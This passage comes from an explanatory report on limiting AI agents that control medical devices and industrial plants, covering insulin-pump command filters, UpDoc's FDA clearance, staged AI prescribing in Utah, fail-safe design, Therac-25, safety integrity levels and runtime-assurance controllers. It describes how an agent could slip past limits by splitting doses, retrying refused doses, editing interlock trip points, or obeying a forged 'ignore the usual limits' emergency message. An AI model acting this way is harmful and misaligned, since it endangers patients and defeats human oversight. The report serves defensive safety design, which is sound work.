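| 2:45 | 7.9 | 10.9 | Refused |

A limit of 10 units an hour would also have refused the fourth order, but it is easier to get around. An agent that ordered 3 units every 20 minutes would stay within that limit at 9 units an hour, but the patient would have 19.5 units of active insulin within four hours. The limit on active insulin would stop the fourth of these orders.

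The limit on each dose is worth having because it works without any record, even though any dose above 10 units would also break the limit on active insulin. The limit on active insulin depends on a complete record. If a nurse gives 6 units by syringe and has not yet written it down, the filter will count 6 units too few. Neither limit is safe for every patient, and the 9 units that the filter passed could be far too much for a child, so a doctor has to set the numbers for each patient.

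A filter for this pump could make its checks in the following order:

1. The request has the agent's own valid signature, and the agent's grant has not expired.
2. The command is on the list, and every field has the right type, including the unit.
3. The patient in the request matches the wristband that a nurse scanned when connecting the pump.
4. The request is less than two minutes old, and the filter has not seen it before.
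5. No nurse or doctor has taken manual control.
6. The dose is no more than 10 units.
7. The agent has made no more than six requests in the past hour, including refused ones.
8. Active insulin would stay at or below 10 units, according to the pump's delivery record and the nurses' chart.
9. The patient's blood sugar, which the filter reads for itself, is high enough for the dose and is not already falling fast.
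10. For a dose above 4 units, a nurse has approved the request.

If the request passes, the filter sends the command, waits for the pump's confirmation, and records both where the agent cannot alter them. It records refusals too.

The filter checks the fixed limit on each dose before it runs the checks that need readings, so it refuses 12 units even if the glucose sensor is broken. Counting refused requests prevents an agent from trying one dose after another until one passes. Approval comes last so that nurses see only requests that have passed the filter. If the nurse takes more than two minutes to answer, the request expires, and the agent has to ask again with a new reading.

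### UpDoc

One product already on the market divides authority in a similar way. On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's software, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared medical software to use language models in conversations with patients, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. UpDoc later became one of the three developers in ARPA-H's heart-care programme.

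A clinician first sets the plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood sugar, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about certain symptoms. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, chat or keypad. According to Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. The FDA's summary calls the part that talks to patients a "Conversation Service" and doesn't mention a language model.

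UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) released with its clearance letter, describes several limits. A dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician chooses another figure. It can rise every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

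The 20% limit has the same weakness as the 10-unit limit on the pump. A patient who started at 20 units and received the largest increase every three days would reach 20 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 124 units, after ten increases. The clinician's maximum dose prevents this. It makes sense to treat increases and decreases differently, because too much insulin can injure a patient within hours, while slightly too little usually does harm much more slowly.

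UpDoc submitted no clinical study. It tested the software, its cyber security and whether people could use it safely, and argued that the product was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without a conversational interface. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that UpDoc's founders earlier led a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based AI for adjusting insulin. That trial may support the general idea, but the FDA's summary does not cite it. The clearance is therefore good evidence that the FDA will accept this division of authority, but it does little to show how patients fare with this product.

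A language model that handles only the conversation, with no authority over doses, can still influence them through the data it supplies to the dosing algorithm. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. If the patient mentions feeling shaky and the model fails to record it as a symptom, the software may not lock. The patient should therefore see and confirm each number before the algorithm uses it.

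The clearance also covers a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for later changes to the software. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions alone, and tests must find no unit conversion errors. But the plan also lets UpDoc update the highest insulin dose that a clinician can configure. The clinician still sets each patient's own maximum, which reduces the risk, but should know when the software's limit has changed.

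UpDoc's software gives instructions to patients and does not drive a pump, so a patient who hears a surprising dose can call the clinic before injecting it. If UpDoc connected the software to a pump, the patient might never see the dose, and the FDA's rules for interoperable pumps would become relevant.

### When a person has to approve

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a human approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. This is sensible advice, but the person approving an action may not notice a mistake.

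Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over other evidence, gives reason to doubt that people will catch an agent's mistakes when they approve its commands. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. No patient's treatment depended on these experimental ratings. But the radiologists were experts looking directly at the evidence, and many people who approve an agent's commands have less expertise or a less direct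 view.

Frequent warnings make the problem worse. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices need no action from staff. People who hear hundreds of these a day become slow to respond or turn them off, which is known as alarm fatigue. Similarly, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the software warned about risks the doctor already knew. But dismissing warnings can become a habit, which can lead doctors to dismiss an important one.

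Approving an agent's requests could easily become a habit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those actions may have been fine, and the figure doesn't show how many people read what they approved.

Suppose an agent makes 200 dosing requests a day on a ward, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If nurses had to approve every request, at 20 seconds each, they would spend over an hour a day doing so and see a dangerous request about once every five days. Few people stay alert when dangerous requests are that rare. If a filter passed the smaller doses and sent only the largest 5% to a nurse, there would be ten requests a day to review, and nurses could check each one properly. The filter would still need limits tight enough to make the other 190 safe without approval.

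Approval works best when the person knows something the agent does not. For example, a nurse can see that the patient has not touched lunch, even if the record shows a meal. A doctor in another building who sees only the agent's summary has much less to add. It also helps if the nurse works out a dose before seeing the agent's, so that the two judgments are separate. This takes too long for routine doses but is reasonable for the largest ones.

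A hospital can also measure whether approval works. Airports check that their X-ray operators are paying attention by occasionally showing them images of weapons that are not in the bags. A hospital could similarly send nurses a few dangerous test requests, which the filter would block even if a nurse approved them. If nurses approve a third of the test requests, the hospital knows that approval catches at most about two thirds of similar mistakes and that the limits have to stop the rest.

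The Five Eyes agencies also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions. This takes fewer resources than human approval, but the agents should at least run on different models, like ARPA-H's supervisor and the agent it checks.

### Earning authority in stages

In Utah, a company has to earn its AI's independence in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams for mild or moderate acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in Becker's Hospital Review that the pilot has three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* both describe the stages, with some differences:

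| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes alone for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% of decisions monthly, and every reported injury or disagreement |

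To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. It must also have missed no "hard stops", the rules that make it refuse certain patients, including those who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. After a serious injury or system failure, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The AI also has a list of permitted commands, because it can choose only from a fixed list of creams and gels.

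Nolla cannot widen this authority by itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company, the AI office and the state's professional licensing division to sign any change to the approved proposal. The company may propose the benchmarks, but the state must approve them. The agreement applies to the company the same principle that forbids an agent to change its own limits.

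The tests for moving up are weaker than they look. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, but physicians who see the AI's answer first may agree partly because of automation bias. Utah had a better comparison for an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with that AI as often as they agreed with one another.

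How much the hard-stop test can show depends on how many patients should have triggered a stop. If only 10 of the early applicants were pregnant, under 18 or otherwise ineligible, and the AI caught all 10, it could still be missing up to about 26% of such people (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The state could get a much firmer answer by testing the AI on several hundred invented ineligible patients before the pilot begins.

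Doctors have challenged Utah's decisions about who may grant this authority. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board can advise but has no veto, because the licensing division signs the agreements. A working group from the board now comments on new proposals, and the state has tightened Doctronic's agreement. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of drugs to advance for that group. A hospital should apply the same rule to an agent, because a good record with insulin is little evidence that the agent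 will handle a blood thinner safely.

*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that in pilots of this kind human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. The stages are meant to do this, and continuous review by a bored physician may not be much safer. The objection is stronger where harm is quick or permanent than for something like an acne cream, which a physician can usually just stop if they find a week later that it was unsuitable. Utah is also less willing to test a use when mistakes would do more harm or be harder to undo.

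For the same reason, a hospital should not copy the second stage for an insulin pump. A weekly review would find an overdose days too late. It would be safer to raise the largest dose the agent may order alone from 1 unit to 2 and later to 4, while nurses still approve anything larger. Each step adds only a little to the harm patients could suffer, and the filter can return to the lowest limit automatically if a patient's blood sugar falls too far.

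The state's permission may also not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah's AI office replies in general terms that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's powers, which does not answer Gerke's question.

### Who may override the limits

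In an emergency, someone may need to take control away from the agent or do something outside its limits. Taking control away should be easy. Any nurse on the ward should be able to stop the agent's orders with one button, without a password or an explanation, while the pump continues its background insulin. In Utah's pilots, a patient can ask for a human at any time without giving a reason. The state also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to people. A hospital should likewise not blame nurses for using the button often.

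Exceeding the agent's limits rarely requires giving it more power. If a patient urgently needs 12 units of insulin and the agent's limit is 10, a doctor can order the dose and a nurse can give it using the pump's own buttons. Both act on their own authority, and the agent's limit doesn't change. The filter then has to count the 12 units as active insulin so that the agent doesn't add to them.

The agent should never be able to declare an emergency itself. "This is an emergency, ignore the usual limits" is an obvious thing for an attacker to write in a forged message, and an agent that believed the message might request more power in good faith. The agent may alert staff, but the person who decides should check the patient or readings from a separate source before acting.

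A hospital may occasionally have good reason to raise the agent's limits, for example when a patient on steroids needs much more insulin for several days. The treating doctor should make that change in advance, for that patient only, with an expiry date and within a ceiling that the hospital's safety committee has set. A second person, such as a pharmacist, should confirm the new limits, because a misplaced decimal in a limit is more dangerous than one in a dose.

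A small hospital may have no pharmacist at 3 a.m., just as a patient with an implant may collapse far from the clinic that holds the device's key. With no pharmacist available, the doctor on duty could raise the limit alone for an hour, after which the old limit returns unless somebody renews the change. The record should show who made the change and why, and a colleague should review it the next day. If doctors need this exception every week, the ordinary limit is probably wrong for that ward, and the safety committee should change it.

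## What should happen when the agent is wrong or stops responding?

Even with careful limits, a harmful command can get through, and an agent can crash or lose its connection halfway through a task. The equipment then has to reach a safe state without the agent's help.

### When stopping is dangerous

A radiotherapy machine is safe when its beam is off, so it is designed to stop when a fault occurs. Engineers call this design fail-safe. A ventilator breathes for a patient and has no safe "off" position, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, perhaps in a simpler way.

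HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes a similar distinction between passive protection, such as cutting the power, and active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep running. A reactor whose chemicals give off heat may need both. A spring can close the feed valve when the power fails, but the chemicals already inside keep reacting, so the cooling and stirring must continue. HSE warns that losing the stirrer blades alone can cause a runaway reaction. It recommends measuring the force needed to turn the stirrer, because the shaft still spins normally after the blades have fallen off.

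| Equipment | Safe state if the agent fails | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy machine | Beam off | Nothing |
| Reactor that gives off heat | Feed closed, cooling and stirring on | Power, cooling water and stirrer |
| Insulin pump | The background rate a doctor has set | Motor and battery |
| Pacemaker | Pacing at a fixed backup rate | Pacing circuit and battery |
| Ventilator | Breathing at settings a clinician chose, with an alarm | Nearly everything, or a nurse with a hand-operated bag |

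One device may need different safe states for different patients. If a hospital pump is giving an opioid painkiller and nobody can confirm the dose, it should probably stop, because too much can stop the patient's breathing. If the same pump is giving a drug that maintains blood pressure in intensive care, stopping it could kill the patient within minutes. The hospital therefore has to choose the safe state for each drug and patient rather than rely on a factory setting.

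Many controllers keep following the last command they received. This works at the water plant, where every value the filter accepts should be safe for at least a few hours, but it is a poor choice if the last command was the mistake. The patients who built OpenAPS had a better solution. They made each command expire, after which the pump returned to a rate that a person had chosen in advance.

### Silence, delay and repetition

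A watchdog timer detects that a program has stopped working. The program has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if the timer runs out, a separate circuit puts the equipment into its safe state.

The timer has to allow for the agent's normal delays but run out before the process becomes dangerous. If a tank could overflow in 20 minutes and its inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close, the timer must run out within 15 minutes. A language model can easily respond in that time. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports an experiment with laboratory heaters in which the model took 34 seconds on average to choose a setting, and 73 seconds at most. But a patient on a ventilator at 15 breaths a minute would miss eight breaths in 34 seconds, so the ventilator should never rely on an agent to trigger each breath.

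A watchdog can also miss a failure if a background routine keeps resetting the timer while the agent is stuck. It is safer to reset the timer only after the agent has read a fresh measurement and sent either a valid request or an explicit "no change". Even then, the watchdog cannot detect a request that is valid but not sensible.

Late commands are dangerous because the process changes while the agent computes its answer. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment, the heaters stayed on while the model worked, so the temperatures it started from soon went out of date. The model took nearly three times as long to answer as it did with a simulated copy of the heaters, mainly because new readings conflicted with its expectations and it had to revise its answers. This is another reason to give every command an expiry time.

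A lost reply can cause a double dose. Suppose an agent orders 3 units of insulin and the pump delivers them, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent repeats the order, the patient may get 6 units. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number, so that the pump can recognise a repeat and resend only the confirmation. Where possible, commands should also give an absolute setting, such as "set the rate to 2 units an hour", which is harmless to repeat, unlike "raise the rate by 1". After any gap in communication, the agent should take new readings before it sends a command. The FDA already requires pump manufacturers to plan for interrupted connections.

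An agent's data feed should mark a missing reading as missing, and never fill the gap with a zero or an old value. Many industrial sensors report a measurement as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A sensor on an empty tank sends 4 milliamps, so its reading cannot be confused with a broken wire, which carries no current. HSE recommends this arrangement, along with a defined response to each kind of fault.

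### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was an early example of the danger of relying on software for safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. Only 11 of the machines were in use, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

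The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment, and a mismatch between the turntable and the beam could be lethal. An older model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL left much of this out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

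The software faults took effect only when an operator acted within a very short window, so thousands of hours of use had not revealed them. The overdose was too intense for the radiation sensors to measure, so they showed a low dose. AECL told two hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but it had injured nobody because its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The two machines differed in other ways, but this is unusually direct evidence for interlocks that don't depend on software.

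In February 1987, the FDA told AECL that correcting the known software errors was not enough and that the turntable needed a hardware interlock. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. AECL's final repairs also included a circuit to detect a dangerous level of radiation and stop the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner write that "there is always another software bug" and advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

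The same advice applies when a hospital or plant adds an AI agent. A year without accidents doesn't justify removing the interlocks to save money, because the interlocks may have prevented accidents the agent would have caused. The Therac-20's software also had a good record, partly because of its interlocks. A plant should record each time an interlock blocks the agent and count it as a mistake by the agent, even though nobody was hurt.

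### Safety integrity levels

In process plants such as refineries, the main protection of this kind is the safety instrumented system. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety equipment, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. According to IEC (2016), the aim of IEC 61511 is a system that can be trusted to achieve or maintain a safe state.

Both standards grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For protection that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the SIL depends on the average probability that the protection will fail when needed:

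| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Safety integrity levels (SILs) are separate from the security levels in IEC 62443, so a safety function could reach SIL 3 and still be accessible to anyone on the plant's network.

The probability of failure depends heavily on testing, because a seized safety valve looks like a working one until somebody tries to close it. If hidden faults appear at a rate of *λ* a year and engineers test the function every *T* years, the average probability of failure is roughly *λT*/2. With one hidden fault per century and a yearly test, it is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.5%, which is within SIL 2. Testing only every five years raises it to 2.5%, which puts the same equipment in SIL 1. The calculation has to include the sensor and the actuator as well as the logic,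 and HSE notes that the actuator is often the least reliable part.

An AI agent counts as a source of danger in this scheme. HSE tells plants to treat a failure of the ordinary control system as a possible start of an accident, not to count that system as a protection against one. Under the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), a plant may not assume that its ordinary control system will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A vendor's promise that its agent makes a dangerous mistake only once in 1,000 years would therefore not justify a cheaper safety system.

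HSE says that even using a learning system for ordinary direct control should count as novel, and making the agent part of the safety system would go further. The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably cover some AI, but not much. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the standard's first part, sorts AI software into classes by how well existing safety methods work on it. The draft covers class I, and class II only with extra requirements from a companion specification. It leaves out class III, where a large language model would probably belong, because nobody can fully specify or test its behaviour. The new edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

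### What an independent interlock is worth

Invented figures show how much an interlock can help. Suppose an agent sends 20 commands a day, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. That is 20 × 365 ÷ 10,000, or 0.73 dangerous commands a year. An interlock that fails 0.5% of the time would let through 0.00365 a year, or about one every 270 years.

This assumes that the agent and the interlock fail independently. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases, the fault that makes the agent send a dangerous command also disables the interlock. If *c* is this shared fraction and *p* is the interlock's ordinary probability of failure, the share of dangerous commands that get through is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. In this example, the share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005, or 10.45%, so a dangerous command would get through about once every 13 years on average.

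| Protection | Average time between dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years |
| Interlock that fails 5% of the time, fully independent | 27 years |
| Interlock that fails 0.5% of the time, fully independent | 270 years |
| Interlock that fails 0.5% of the time, with 10% shared faults | 13 years |
| Interlock that fails 0.05% of the time, with 10% shared faults | 14 years |

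If 10% of faults are shared, making the interlock ten times more reliable gains the plant less than a year. A mediocre but fully independent interlock does twice as well. The plant should therefore spend money on separating the two systems before buying a better interlock.

The 10% figure is pessimistic but not absurd. Tables in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2023) use 1%, 5% and 10% as the share of faults that affect duplicate parts together. If that share were 1%, the plant in this example could expect one dangerous command to get through about every 92 years.

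An agent and an interlock can share a fault in several ways. If both rely on one level sensor and it sticks, the agent can overfill the tank without the interlock reacting. An agent that can edit the interlock's trip point can disable it by mistake, much as the Triton attackers could have done on purpose. Frequent data requests can also slow a controller's other tasks. HSE warns that remote diagnostic tools can likewise divert a processor from time-critical tasks. Even if the agent and interlock use separate sensors, one technician can miscalibrate both in the same way.

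If a command filter runs on the agent's computer, a single power cut or software update could affect both the filter and the agent. The filter still reduces the number of dangerous commands that reach the interlock, but it should not be the only protection.

The human operator is a weaker safeguard than many managers think. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action 10% of the time, or 1% if the alarms and training are designed with exceptional care. At 10%, an operator who is the only safeguard would miss one of this agent's dangerous commands about every 14 years, which is about as good as the interlock with shared faults.

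Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, objects to calculations of this kind because nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a specific software flaw. AECL's safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification. After the second overdose, AECL repaired a switch and claimed that the machine was safer by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed. Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began, and by 2017 it had gone 54 years without losing one in the programme.

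Her objection applies to the 1 in 10,000 figure. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate was below that, a plant would need about 30,000 commands without a dangerous one. That would take four years at 20 a day, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. But the argument for independence does not depend on this number, because with 10% of faults shared, at least a tenth of the agent's dangerous commands get through whatever its error rate.

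The error rate still affects maintenance. HSE's rule of thumb is to test protection about ten times as often as the plant is likely to need it. At 0.73 dangerous commands a year, that means a test about every seven weeks. An agent that sent 200 commands a day at the same error rate would trigger the interlock about seven times a year, and the plant's operator would have to assess the interlock under the stricter rules for equipment in frequent use.

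### A simple controller in reserve

An interlock usually stops something, which is little help when the process has to continue. The simplex architecture instead hands control to a second controller. Engineers developed it in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, which nobody has to prove safe. This could be an AI agent.
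- A simple backup controller that engineers have verified.
- A monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still recover. For example, suppose a tank has a limit of 10 metres, and the worst possible inflow raises the level by 0.1 metres a minute. The monitor checks the level once a minute, and the backup controller takes four minutes to close the inlet valve. The level could rise by up to 0.5 metres between the last satisfactory check and the valve closing, so the monitor must switch at 9.5 metres. If it waited until 10 metres, the tank could overflow even if the backup controller worked correctly.

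*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on fighter aircraft. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls it up, then returns control to the pilot. The manoeuvre is much cruder than a good pilot's flying, but it only has to avoid the ground.

This design suits AI agents because it does not require anyone to understand the agent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learning controller's authority without having to fully verify the controller. Many plants already have the backup controller. At the water plant, for example, the PLC can hold a fixed chlorine setpoint that the operators chose.

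The backup controller and the switching rule are the difficult parts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the rule separately for each use. They also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If this happens automatically when the level drops below 9.5 metres, a mistaken agent could repeatedly bring the tank back to the limit. HSE advises against safety trips that reset themselves unless there is a good reason, which suggests that a person should decide whether to reconnect the agent.

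### Slowing down near a limit

A control barrier function is a gentler method, because it adjusts the agent's command instead of replacing the agent. Engineers first define a safety margin, *h*, which is positive when the process is safe and zero at the limit. They then restrict how quickly the margin can shrink. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the rule for a controller that acts in steps:

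*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − *λ*) × *h*(now)

where *λ* is the largest fraction of the margin that the process may use up in one step.

For the same tank, the margin is 10 metres minus the level. At a level of 9 metres, the margin is 1 metre. If *λ* is 20%, at least 0.8 metres must remain after the next step, so the level may rise by no more than 0.2 metres, whatever the agent asks for. If the agent keeps asking for the largest rise it can get, the steps become smaller:

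| Step | Level (m) | Margin (m) | Largest rise allowed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 9.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 9.36 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 9.49 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

After *k* steps, the margin is at least (1 − *λ*)ᵏ times its starting value. This lower bound approaches zero but never becomes negative, so the tank never overflows.

The filter changes the agent's request as little as possible, as *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains. When the level is at 9 metres, the filter cuts a request to raise it by 0.5 metres to 0.2 metres, but leaves a request for 0.1 metres unchanged. Engineers choose how early the filter intervenes by setting *λ*. If *λ* is 1, the filter allows anything that stays within the limit, and as *λ* approaches zero, it slows the process long before the limit.

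The proof assumes that the filter can predict the next level exactly. Suppose rain adds 1 centimetre at every step and the filter doesn't account for it. If the agent always takes the largest rise allowed, the level will settle where the rain cancels the filter's correction. With a *λ* of 20%, that is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 centimetres above the limit. If the engineers know the heaviest likely rain, they can allow for this by setting the filter's limit at least 5 centimetres below the real one.

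Timing can also break the guarantee. Some barrier functions are designed for a filter that acts continuously, but a computer acts in steps. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) found that this mismatch can make the filter switch rapidly back and forth or let the process cross its limit.

### Tests on real and simulated equipment

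AI has controlled large industrial equipment since before modern language models. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling in a Google data centre by up to 40%, with operators carrying out its recommendations. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly, and DeepMind put the average energy saving at about 30%. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the best one. The data centre's control system then checked that action against its own limits. The AI discarded actions it was unsure about, and operators could switch back to ordinary control at any time. Because the AI was a specialised predictor that read only sensor data, nobody could have misled it with a hidden instruction in an email.

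Tests of language models have mostly been smaller. Vyas and Mercangöz used two small laboratory heaters, with a fan cooling one of them, and asked a model to keep their average temperature on target. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary controller of the kind factories have used for decades. In simulation, GPT-3.5's error was 0.62, about three times the ordinary controller's 0.21, and the newer GPT-4o's was 0.82. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but the ordinary controller also costs almost nothing to run and responds at once.

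The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. One model gave both heaters the same power although one heater was already hotter. Another did not account for heat escaping into the room. In one comparison, a model's prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds.

Other language-model agents checked each command and sent bad ones back for revision. On the real heaters, they sent commands back 20 times for failing the power check. In principle, a conservative fallback or a person takes over if the agents can't agree on a safe command. In the heater test, the system instead applied the best command available after a fixed number of attempts. This was harmless with heaters limited to 0.3 watts, but it would be unacceptable for running a reactor.

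Repeated checking worked better on a planning task. Vyas and Mercangöz gave models abstract maps of a plant's possible states and asked for a route from a fault back to normal operation. On the largest maps, GPT-4o's first route was valid 80% of the time, and it always found a valid one within five corrections. A small open model succeeded in only 30% of cases. The maps were random networks, not modeled on a physical plant, so the test shows that checking can correct a plan but not that the plan would work in a factory.

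In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) replaced the language-model checkers with fixed rules. The language model could only observe the plant and propose actions. A separate program checked each proposal against the plant's piping diagrams to confirm that the equipment existed and could perform the action, and to identify the downstream effects. It also checked each proposal against a list of actions forbidden in that scenario.

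Schall tested this design in five simulated scenarios. The model proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the checker caught every unsafe action of the kinds it covered. It also caught all 43 faulty proposals that Schall had written to test it. This is strong evidence for using fixed rules rather than a second language model as the checker, but the checker would still have let through a dangerous action if no rule forbade it and the diagrams allowed it.

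Most of this work has not yet been tried in real plants. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) also uses written rules to check a model's commands. It describes tests with physical hardware as a necessary next step, because real sensors are noisy and real actuators are imperfect. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* used simulation partly because experiments on physical equipment are slow to set up. Joo and Kim's work on an air-handling plant is a valuable exception, though the process was slow and its safety limits were easy to write down.

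### Bodies and open environments

Unlike a tank with a rim, a human body has no limit that everybody can agree on. The dose of a sedative that barely calms one patient may stop another's breathing, and the safe dose for either can change overnight. A robot in a home has a similar problem, because nobody can list everything it must not do. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an Indian edition of an international report, lists complex environments and vague specifications among the risk factors for AI. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters* says that barrier functions are generally difficult to derive, and *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) says the same of backup controllers that engineers can prove safe.

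*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* describes a design that partly avoids the second difficulty, because its backup controller doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. While the system runs, the monitor checks a short plan that starts with the main controller's next command and ends in a safe state. If the plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. But the monitor still needs a reliable model of what the equipment will do and a definition of "safe", and doctors lack both for many patients.

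Doctors can still set useful limits without a complete model of the body. The limit on active insulin, for example, needs only a record of recent doses and a rough idea of how quickly insulin wears off. It can prevent the most obvious overdoses, though it will not find the best dose. A hospital can also narrow the range of situations the agent faces by using it only for adults on one ward who have a working glucose sensor and a nurse nearby. If nobody can write even rough limits for a task, that is a good reason to have the agent recommend actions rather than take them.

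The objection is most convincing for drugs where too little is as dangerous as too much. A patient in intensive care may need more of a blood-pressure drug one minute and less the next, so no preset rate is safe for long. If the agent fails, the pump can hold its current rate for a few minutes and sound an alarm, but then a nurse has to take over. HSE counts an operator as part of the safety system whenever safety depends on that person's action. The hospital has a workable fallback if the rate stays safe for ten minutes and a nurse can always reach the bed in three. But if the only nurse on duty may be busy with another emergency for fifteen minutes, the agent should not be adjusting that drug, because nobody can be relied on to take over in time.

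## Who is liable when an agent's command causes harm?

If the safeguards fail and somebody is hurt, several companies may have contributed. No published court decision seems to have involved an AI agent commanding a medical device, so lawyers have to reason from older cases. A hypothetical case shows where they might start.

A woman with type 1 diabetes controls her insulin pump with the maker's phone app. She also subscribes to a general AI assistant. She pays a one-person company $5 a month for a program, here called the link, that lets the assistant operate the pump's app. One evening she asks the assistant to deliver insulin for her dinner.

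| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:02 | The assistant orders 6 units, the right dose for the meal |
| 7:03 | The link presses "confirm" in the app, and the pump delivers the dose |
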